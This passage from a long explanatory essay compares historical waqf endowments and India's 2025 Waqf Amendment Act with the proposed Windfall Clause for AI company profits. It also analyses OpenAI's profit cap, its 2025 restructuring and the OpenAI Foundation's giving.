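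The protection that had defeated most of the Mamluk sultans' attempts to seize waqfs was much weaker by the nineteenth century. Kuran thinks the long record of self-dealing had made waqfs look less sacred, so seizing them seemed less impious. Reformers also wanted to weaken the clerics who lived on waqf income. European governments encouraged the reformers because European citizens wanted to buy land that waqfs had taken off the market, and European banks wanted the Ottoman state to repay its debts.

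### India's 2025 act

India still has 872,328 waqf properties covering more than 3.8 million acres, according to a government database cited in Shrivastava's *UMEED portal and the crisis of trust*. Each state has a Waqf Board that supervises the mutawallis. The Waqf (Amendment) Act, in force since April 2025, took away the boards' power to declare a property waqf and required them to have non-Muslim members. It also let people create a waqf only if they had practised Islam for at least five years.

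The act also abolished "waqf by user", the rule that land could become a waqf without a deed if it had long been used as, for example, a mosque or graveyard. If the government claimed waqf land as its own, a government officer would decide the dispute, and the land would not count as waqf until the officer had decided.

The government had reason to complain. The Leaflet's *Supreme Court refuses to stay Waqf (Amendment) Act in entirety* reports that Andhra Pradesh's board had listed thousands of acres of government land as waqf. A board that can declare other people's land to be its own needs some check. But the act gave the decision to someone who worked for the government, which was the rival claimant.

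On 15 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on requests to suspend the act until it could decide whether the law was constitutional. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Waqf Amendment Act, 2025* explains that the judges would suspend a new law only in "rare and exceptional" cases. They left most of the act in force, including the end of waqf by user, but blocked the officer's power to decide disputes because deciding citizens' property rights is a job for the courts. According to LiveLaw (2025), disputed land remains waqf until a tribunal or court rules on who owns it.

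The judges also suspended the five-year rule until the states decide how to establish who is a practising Muslim. They limited non-Muslims to four seats on the central council and three on each state board, according to The New Indian Express's *SC to hear pleas challenging Waqf (Amendment) Act's validity* (2026).

Mutawallis also had to register their properties on a new government website. By the December 2025 deadline they had registered only about 216,000, roughly a quarter. Shrivastava sees this as a sign of distrust and official incompetence. Rates ranged from 90% in Punjab to less than 1% in West Bengal. But another 213,000 applications were waiting for approval, so mutawallis had tried to register about half. The website kept crashing, and many older properties have no papers.

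A public register would make it much easier to notice when a mutawalli sells a shop or rents it out cheaply. It would also give the government a list of properties whose owners cannot prove their title. How much the register helps the beneficiaries depends on whether an independent court decides what happens to those properties.

In July 2026 the Supreme Court left in place limits that a lower court had imposed on Kerala's Waqf Board, but removed a requirement that the board work under a government official's supervision (Hindustan Times, *Supreme Court refuses to stay Kerala HC curbs on Waqf Board*, 2026). The next month, the board asked for four more months to register about 25,000 of its 60,000 properties (Hindustan Times, *SC seeks Centre reply on Kerala Waqf Board plea*, 2026). The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the act is constitutional. In November it set the next hearing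 for 21 January 2027.

### Were waqfs really so rigid?

Kuran describes the findings of several historians who think waqfs adapted better than their rules suggest. Miriam Hoexter studied an Algiers waqf that supported the holy cities of Mecca and Medina. Its managers increased the endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries through shrewd sales, purchases and exchanges. Ronald Jennings found that courts in the Black Sea port of Trabzon let managers make repairs, adjust payments and offer long, cheap leases to tenants who would improve a property.

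Haim Gerber describes a rich seventeenth-century mosque whose congregation had moved away. A Palestinian jurist was asked whether its endowment could go to another mosque, and replied that the law left room for interpretation. The cash waqf was also an adaptation, which the empire's chief jurist, Ebussuud Efendi, approved on condition that its loans took the legal form of a sale and charged no more than 15%.

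Kuran accepts these examples but doubts that they show how waqfs usually fared. Court records leave out the changes that mutawallis never attempted because a lawsuit seemed too likely. He adds that a change which depended on a friendly judge was slower and less secure than one the law openly allowed. His point about the records is fair, but it makes his claim difficult to test, since there is no way to count changes that nobody proposed.

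He also argues that managers who constantly had to bend the rules taught people to disrespect the law. His evidence includes a 2000 survey of how corrupt business people thought countries were, scored out of 10, with higher scores meaning less corruption. Five Middle Eastern and North African countries averaged 4.3, and western Europe averaged 7.7. Colonial rule, oil money and dictatorship could all have contributed to that gap, so it is weak evidence about the effects of medieval waqf deeds.

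Abdur-Rashid blames the waqf's decline mostly on confiscation. He writes that governments and colonial powers took the property and then failed to provide the services it had paid for. Soon after conquering Algeria, France declared waqf land there public property, and in 1844 it confiscated the endowments. Abdur-Rashid also quotes Charles McFarlane, a nineteenth-century British observer who found no charity on Rhodes except one soup kitchen. McFarlane accused Ottoman reformers of having "laid their greedy hands on nearly all" of the empire's waqfs.

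Confiscation can explain why so many waqfs collapsed in the nineteenth century, but not what happened to Shiraz's endowments five hundred years earlier or how a governor got onto the payroll of Hürrem's waqf while it still had its land. Still, Kuran concedes that reformers exaggerated the waqfs' inefficiency and that officials at every level of the new ministries stole from them. Neglect and self-dealing probably made waqfs easier to seize, and many beneficiaries were probably worse off after the seizure.

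Evidence that waqfs could change does not show that they changed for the better. The Algiers managers used their freedom to enlarge the endowment, but the mutawallis of Bursa and Jerusalem used theirs to benefit themselves or people with influence.

### Terms that go stale and terms that someone can capture

An endowment whose terms nobody can change will sooner or later spend money on something that no longer matters, but anyone with the power to change them may do so for his own benefit or under pressure from someone stronger.

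Islamic jurists faced this problem with disaster relief. They disagreed about whether a waqf could have a temporary purpose, such as helping the victims of one flood. In practice it could, and the mutawalli would later use the income to help victims of the next flood. But he could not ordinarily use it to build a dam. A dam might well save more people, but a mutawalli who was free to spend the money on flood prevention could have protected his own farm first.

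Requiring a judge's approval was a sensible compromise, and it seems to have worked reasonably well in Trabzon. It failed where judges took bribes or where nobody with a reason to object knew about the deal.

European lawmakers put limits on founders much earlier. From the fourteenth century, English judges discouraged arrangements that let a donor control property indefinitely after his death, and a French law of 1560 stopped founders of similar trusts from binding more than two generations of beneficiaries. English courts also developed a doctrine called *cy-près*. If a charity's purpose fails, as when the inn it supports stands empty, a judge can move its money to a similar purpose, but the trustees can't choose any cause they like.

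Egypt, Turkey, Morocco and Iran have all rewritten their waqf laws since the nineteenth century. Modern waqfs are legal persons, often with a board of mutawallis (trustees) that can sell a farm and buy shares if that would serve the waqf's purpose better. A board makes it harder for one trustee to trade the waqf's good farm for his uncle's bad one, but it offers little protection if the government appoints all its members.

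## The Windfall Clause: a contract to give away extreme AI profits

A company that signed the Windfall Clause would hand over little or nothing at first, whereas the founder of a waqf handed over shops or farmland he already owned. The company would promise a share of profits it would probably never earn, and would run its business as before.

*Windfall Clause*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the original idea. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggested that an AI company could keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with all of humanity. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues, who worked at an Oxford research centre and received some of their funding from OpenAI, developed this into the outline of a contract. They wrote that they were "not very confident" that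 companies ought to adopt it.

They thought signing early would not only cost little but also make negotiations fairer, because no one would yet be much richer than everyone else.

### What a company would owe

The payment would depend on a company's yearly profit before tax, measured as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket, so a company would always keep more by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the rates below as an illustration. The dollar figures assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its current level.

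| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with $500 billion in profit would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $380 billion. That comes to $3.8 billion, less than 0.8% of its profit.

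A company with $2 trillion in profit would owe $10.8 billion on the part in the second bracket and $160 billion on the $800 billion above that bracket. It would pay $170.8 billion in total, or about 8.5% of its profit.

The clause is therefore much less demanding than its 20% and 50% rates suggest. Even a company that earned $1.2 trillion would give away only 0.9% of it, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that a typical large American company already gives about 1% of its profits to charity. They found it hard to imagine any company reaching the 50% bracket.

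The small early payments are meant to get the company used to paying and give the recipients practice in handling the money. They are also meant to make it harder for the company to argue in court, years later, that it had never meant to be bound.

A bigger weakness is that the brackets apply to each company separately, so the clause collects much less when profits are spread across several companies. If one company earned $6 trillion, it would owe about $971 billion. If five companies earned $1.2 trillion each, they would owe $54 billion in total, although the AI industry would be taking the same share of the world's output.

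O'Keefe and colleagues also considered alternatives to basing the obligation on profits. A company's stock market value is harder to understate without upsetting shareholders, but a company whose obligation depended on it might owe money in a year when it made no profit. They also mention limiting what each investor can earn, as OpenAI did at the time.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possibilities for the distributor, the organisation that would receive the money.

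The first was a group of experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would fund whatever projects did the most good per dollar. Several might have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. The second was a Windfall Trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third was a group of specialist teams that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

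Equal shares would leave the least room for favouritism. The managers of Hürrem's soup kitchen could add rich families to the payroll because her deed described the beneficiaries loosely, and a rule that everyone gets the same amount is much easier to check. But divided among about 8.2 billion people, the $170.8 billion from the second example would give each person only about $21 a year. An expert fund could do far more for the very poor, provided that nobody took control of it for their own benefit.

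Two details of these sketches would help companies recover some of what they gave. The Windfall Trust could offer to buy the company or its assets, which would return part of the money to investors, though the trust would own what it bought. The specialist teams could accept AI services instead of cash. Kedah's farmers met their zakat quotas with damp rice, and a company that paid in services would be similarly tempted to overvalue them. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow such payments only when a team had asked for the service.

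### Why directors could sign, and why they might want to

Directors of an American company must act in its best interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Delaware judges rarely second-guess a business decision, and they allow corporate gifts of a reasonable size. They have used the limit on tax-deductible donations, then 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable.

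Under the brackets above, the payment would exceed 10% of profit once profit passed about $2.3 trillion. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its likely cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, an absurd salary for the head of such a small company. The grant was still reasonable in 2005, because nobody could have known then that the options would earn so much.

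*The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost of signing for a hypothetical company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments by 10% a year and accounting for the 99% chance of owing nothing, the expected cost has a present value of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

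This result depends heavily on the windfall being far in the future. If the payments began ten years after signing instead of 41, it would be about $17 billion. If the chance of a windfall were also 10% instead of 1%, it would be $170 billion, which directors could hardly describe as ordinary corporate giving. The legal argument was therefore easier to make in 2020 than it is for a leading AI company now.

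Shareholders would also have to object quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues expect Delaware courts to reject most challenges brought more than three years after signing, because the alleged wrong is the decision to sign and later payments don't restart the three-year period. They think that even if a challenge succeeded, a court would be reluctant to take the money away from a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

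It is less clear why a company would want to sign. Besides goodwill, O'Keefe and colleagues point to recruitment, citing a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. They also think signing could protect a company from heavy taxes or nationalisation, since people who expected to share in its success would have a reason to defend it.

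*The Windfall Clause* gives a precedent for this last motive. During the development of the atomic bomb, a mining company in the Belgian Congo made enormous profits from uranium. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

However, companies are less likely to sign once they expect a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues use this point to reassure companies that worry signing would look boastful. They argue that if directors do their duty to shareholders, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. The clause may therefore attract mainly companies that will never owe much.

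### Could the clause make an AI race safer?

Bova and colleagues offer companies another reason to sign: the clause might reduce the danger of a race to build transformative AI. They start from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that model, each company has a capability, c, which is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1 to the winner.

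A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to the others, where e is their enmity. It is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1, and as good as winning themselves when e is 0.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, e is 0.5 and everyone knows everyone's capabilities. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To catch up, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2 on average. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by catching up. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would overtake it. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

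Bova and colleagues then let all the companies pledge a share, τ, of the prize to good causes. Donation enmity, written here as d, is how much companies dislike the money going to those causes. If d is 0, they value the donations as highly as money they keep, and if d is 1, the donations are as bad for them as a disaster.

The pledge lowers the value of winning to 1 − τd. It also makes losing less painful, because the same causes receive the money whoever wins. The effect on safety is the same as multiplying e by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

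If the companies in the example pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, e effectively falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.64, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%. Both companies' expected payoffs rise, the leader's from 0.4 to 0.51 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.35.

Companies often gain from even larger pledges. In a typical two-company race, where neither knows who is ahead when it signs, both gain from pledging the entire prize if d is at most about 0.4. They will accept a higher d when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. But a leader so far ahead that it would have been perfectly safe anyway can only lose by signing.

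The model assumes that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A company confident in its own safety would see little benefit in the pledge. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single company could block it.

Getting every company to sign could also create a legal problem. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of the clause under English law, warns that the competition authority might treat industry-wide adoption as collusion. The contracts would then be void, and companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The study considers this unlikely but still advises companies not to publicise their pledges loudly or urge rivals to sign. That advice is hard to follow because the clause needs every rival to join, and companies are supposed to sign it for the goodwill.

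Bova and colleagues conclude that the clause is highly credible because companies have no incentive to leave it in the middle of the race. But the winner may have one afterwards. Once the leader in the example has won safely, it keeps 0.8 if it honors the pledge and 1 if it breaks it, and it has already benefited from a safer race. If its rivals expect it to break the pledge, losing is as bad for them as it would be without the clause, so they have no reason to be more careful. The model gives a reason why companies might want a binding clause, but something outside the model has to make it binding.

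### Investors, loopholes and control of the money

Investors may prefer companies that have not signed, which can offer them a larger share of any windfall. A scrupulous company might then lose the race for lack of money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors shares with a better claim to the profits. That would protect new investors but could weaken the pledge. If the clause applied to 100 old shares and the company issued 900 exempt ones, it would cover only a tenth of the profits. Bova and colleagues' condition that everyone must sign is a better answer, if companies can meet it.

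A signatory could also try to make its profits look smaller. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the simplest tricks well. The contract can count the profits of every subsidiary, and the company cannot lawfully pay its shareholders money it already owes under the contract. If a signatory sells its AI to a company that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit, so shareholders gain nothing by selling for less than the technology is worth.

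The timing of profits is harder to control. A company that earned $2.4 trillion in one year and nothing in the next would owe about $251 billion. If it spread the same profit evenly over both years, it would owe less than $22 billion in total. A company might do this by bringing forward the cost of new data centres, and an outsider could not easily tell whether it had a good business reason.

The AI researcher Jan Leike raised a more general worry in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* in 2020. Leike argues that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause for that year. If lawyers had drafted the clause years earlier on a generous budget of $10 million, the company would outspend them by a million to one. Leike found no lawsuit with a spending ratio much above a thousand to one.

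Leike's figures fit a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the brackets above, the company would owe about $2 trillion. It would have less to gain by escaping the clause, but $2 trillion is still 200,000 times the drafting budget. A reader of Leike's critique replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, because the judge and the evidence matter more. That is probably true of a single trial, but it is less reassuring when the company can also spend the money lobbying for a new law.

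Another objection is that the clause could make racing worse if the winning company's chief executive chose the causes. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers feel the same about the donations. But a chief executive who controlled the money might value it almost as much as profit, while rivals might dread it going to political campaigns they opposed.

Suppose that, in the example above, companies pledge half the prize and the winner values the donations as highly as money it keeps, but the losers' donation enmity is 0.8. The runner-up would then want to win more than it would without the clause. The leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to about 0.31, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 69%.

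In all three of O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches, the money goes to a separate body, which answers most of this objection. But they also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to win their cooperation. That influence would have to be small, because the clause makes a race safer only if the losers can accept how the winner's money is spent.

### Who would sue?

Someone has to take the company to court if it breaks the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that could help the company in court. The small payments in the second bracket, such as the $3.8 billion in the first example, would also help pay for lawyers, although a distributor that depended on this income might hesitate to upset the company that provided it.

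Someone also needs to monitor the distributor. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor and sue its managers. The poor of an English parish had no one with these rights to defend their share of the tithe.

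Even a determined distributor might win very little. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by the law student who wrote the study of English law, argues that English courts would often fail to compensate the distributor properly. If a company has already earned the windfall and refuses to pay, the court can at least calculate the debt. Damages are much harder to calculate if the company breaches the clause before there is any windfall.

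Suppose a company breaks its contract by secretly selling a promising AI system for $50 billion to a buyer that has not signed the clause. The sale alone would be too small to trigger a payment. The distributor would have to use technical evidence that the company controls to persuade a judge that the system might have earned trillions. If the judge put the chance at 1%, the damages for losing one $170.8 billion payment would be about $1.7 billion. If the judge dismissed the windfall as "remote speculation", the distributor would get nothing for it.

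A court can sometimes order a company to keep its promise instead of paying damages. But English judges may refuse when they think money is an adequate remedy, and they might well think so here because the promise is to pay money. They also won't make the company break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. So the company could avoid such an order over its technology by selling it to such a buyer before the distributor found out.

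The author suggests several repairs. The contract could let a panel of experts decide how likely a windfall was, though the company would try to appoint sceptics. It could also stop the company from arguing that a windfall was too speculative to count, but the author expects courts would probably strike this out as an excessive penalty. Courts would be more likely to enforce a promise of unique shares, because they are more willing to order a company to hand over something that money can't replace.

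Requiring the company to give notice before it transfers any important technology might help most, because the distributor could then ask a court to block the transfer. But the company might ignore this duty too, and the distributor would need enough access to the company's business to detect a violation.

The author acknowledges being a student and the limits of studying one country. Damages work in broadly similar ways in other countries whose law descends from England's, but the parties could choose the law of a place with stronger remedies. The author found English law more encouraging on other points, seeing no serious risk that directors would break their duties by signing. The author also thought a distributor could easily make the contract binding by promising something in return.

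### What has happened since 2020

As of late 2026, no AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The researcher behind the English study planned to cover seven countries' laws but shelved the project in 2023.

The idea of a fund for everyone has attracted more interest than the contract that was supposed to pay for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes the Windfall Trust as a project to design a fund belonging to all of humanity. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova proposed using the fund to pay a basic income to the poorest people first, then gradually raising the minimum. This would solve the problem of $21 a head by giving up equal payments at the start, but someone would have to decide who was poorest.

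The project has since turned to governments. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policies for handling job losses and other economic disruption from AI, and offers to help countries prepare plans. Governments can act without waiting for companies to volunteer, which avoids the clause's most obvious failure so far.

Companies that want to share their wealth have chosen arrangements that leave them more control than the Windfall Clause would. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic is setting up its public benefit fund as a company it wholly owns. Under the clause, Anthropic would have owed the money to a separate organisation that could sue for it.

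## OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI made its main windfall pledge in 2019, a year before O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause. OpenAI capped what investors could earn and promised everything above the cap to a nonprofit. In October 2025, before the nonprofit had received any of this money, OpenAI replaced the promise with an ordinary block of shares. The exchange made the nonprofit the largest US charity by assets, but it could also cost the nonprofit trillions of dollars if OpenAI ever earns a true windfall.

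### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap agreed in advance, and the nonprofit would own the rest (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment.

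TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. The investor would keep all of a $600 million return, but if the return were $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. Even a spectacularly successful investment could therefore fall below the cap. Above it, however, the nonprofit was entitled to 100% of the returns, twice the top rate in the Windfall Clause.

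OpenAI added some protections. Investors and employees signed documents that began by stating that the mission came before their financial returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could own stakes in the company, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI also warned, "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI negotiated separate caps with later investors, including Microsoft, which was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019). *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, relays a 2021 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the cap was "single digits now". A lower cap leaves more for the nonprofit. If the cap were eight times the investment, an investor whose $10 million returned $600 million would keep $80 million, and the nonprofit would get $520 million.

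However, the later investments were far larger. The Decoder reports that Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits. With a cap of eight times the investment, $13 billion could earn $104 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. In 2023 OpenAI also reportedly agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of eight times would reach about 50 times after a decade, so the nonprofit's claim could shrink greatly even with a cap still in place.

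### The exchange of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan for restructuring would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

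OpenAI removed its profit caps. According to the company's *Our structure*, all owners now hold the same kind of stock, which can rise in value without limit. The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not disclosed the exact threshold price or the number of shares.

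*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers protection against AI risks. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

### What the nonprofit would receive

The table roughly compares the old and new terms, assuming that OpenAI's value is money its owners will eventually receive. Under the old terms, investors and employees take everything up to their combined cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest. The combined cap is not public, so the table uses two possible values, $500 billion and $2 trillion. For the new terms, the calculation assumes that the Foundation keeps its 26% and OpenAI issues no more shares.

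| Value of OpenAI | Old terms, combined cap of $500 billion | Old terms, combined cap of $2 trillion | New terms, without the warrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the combined cap was $2 trillion, the new terms are better for the nonprofit as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $2.7 trillion, but that threshold falls to about $680 billion if the cap was $500 billion. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. At that valuation, the old terms would be worth more to the nonprofit if the cap was $500 billion.

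The warrant could help only in the bottom row, because it requires a tenfold rise from the 2025 price, which would value OpenAI above $5 trillion. If it lifted the Foundation's stake from 26% to 35%, the Foundation would have $3.5 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion. To match the $8 trillion it would have received under the old terms, the Foundation would need about 2.7 new shares for every existing OpenAI share, which is more than any plausible warrant would provide.

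The Foundation's percentage will also fall when OpenAI sells new shares. At 20%, it would have $2 trillion in the bottom row.

### Was the trade worth it?

Critics of the restructuring say that the public lost the part of its claim that had no upper limit, which was the part meant for a windfall. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion and the combined cap were $2 trillion, the public would get $5.4 trillion less under the new terms than under the old ones, or about $660 less for every person alive.

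OpenAI responds that the old claim might never have paid anything, whereas the shares are valuable now. Taylor writes that the Foundation has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If OpenAI turned out to be worth $1 trillion and the combined cap was $2 trillion, the old claim would have paid the Foundation nothing, while its shares would be worth $260 billion.

The trade therefore looks worse for the nonprofit the more likely OpenAI is to become enormously valuable. Suppose the combined cap was $2 trillion and OpenAI will end up worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Leaving out the warrant, the new terms are worth more to the nonprofit on average only if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is below about 5%. That is awkward for OpenAI, which said in 2019 that if it succeeded it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and employees.

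A charity could still reasonably prefer the shares. A safe $260 billion may do more good than a small chance of $8 trillion, especially if some of the money would be useful only before powerful AI arrives.

OpenAI also argues that it needed ordinary shares to raise enough money. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. Investors had pushed for the change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion funding round in 2025 on terms that let it invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

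If the cap would have left OpenAI short of money, the company would probably have been worth less under the old terms, so comparing the two sets of terms at the same company value is misleading. With a combined cap of $2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2.6 trillion from a company worth $4.6 trillion under the old terms, or from one worth $10 trillion under the new terms. In that case, the restructuring would have to more than double OpenAI's eventual value for the nonprofit to come out ahead.

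That could happen, because an AI company that cannot pay for computing power may fall behind and end up worth very little. Raising the money under the cap would also have weakened the nonprofit's claim, because another $100 billion capped at eight times the investment would have put up to $800 billion more in investor returns ahead of it.

But investors might have accepted a cap. Someone who invested when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, with returns capped at eight times the investment, would have lost nothing to the cap until the company was worth about $4 trillion. Microsoft had invested billions under the old structure. Investors naturally preferred shares without a cap, but that preference alone does not show that OpenAI had to remove the cap to raise the money.

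### What the attorneys general secured

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and Jennings's office described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

She and Bonta used this position mainly to protect the Foundation's control. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of an AI model, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company.

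Bonta put his conditions into a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which provides a kind of outside oversight that the profit cap lacked. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to change who controls the company, change the company's mission, seriously weaken its own voting rights or move either headquarters out of California. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

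The conditions do much less to protect the money. They set no minimum for grants and don't guarantee the Foundation any percentage of the company. The 21 days' notice gives the attorney general time to sue but no automatic veto. The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the special shares through which the Foundation controls the company.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman, the chief executive. But almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not use it without risking the company.

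When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to move a second Foundation director off the company's board. If the interests of the Foundation and the company diverge, most of the Foundation's directors will be responsible for both.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI over its shift towards profit. He accused it of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching its leaders. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wanted a court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion.

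After a three-week trial in May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI. They found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and, Fortune (2026) reports, did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. As Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, the verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

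The case was decided on the filing deadline, so the jury never ruled on whether the central accusation was true. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt nevertheless told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts".

Musk's case went to trial, but The Next Web notes that the verdict also left open whether donors have standing to challenge a nonprofit's conversion. The attorneys general clearly have standing, but they had chosen to negotiate.

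A deadline for suing is particularly hard to meet when a promise changes in stages. OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019, took a further $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and removed the cap in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit still owned the excess profits, while one who waited until the cap was gone might be told that the breach had happened years earlier. Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss Musk's case before trial because he offered a timeline that put his claims within the three-year limit, so the jury had to decide when the three years began. The Latter-day Saint donors also lost their latest case because they missed a deadline.

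### What the Foundation has given

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets.

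Most of that went to 208 American community groups. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

This is a large increase, but $1 billion is only 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. Pollard and Grantham-Philips explain that an American foundation must normally distribute at least 5% of its assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here. That rule covers only private foundations, and the OpenAI Foundation is not one, so its board can choose to spend more slowly.

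The Foundation has good reasons to start slowly. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which the company does not plan to list publicly until 2027. The Foundation was also still hiring in August 2026, when it advertised more than 20 jobs, including one for someone to run its grant operations. A charity that tried to give away $8 billion with only a few staff would probably waste a lot of it.

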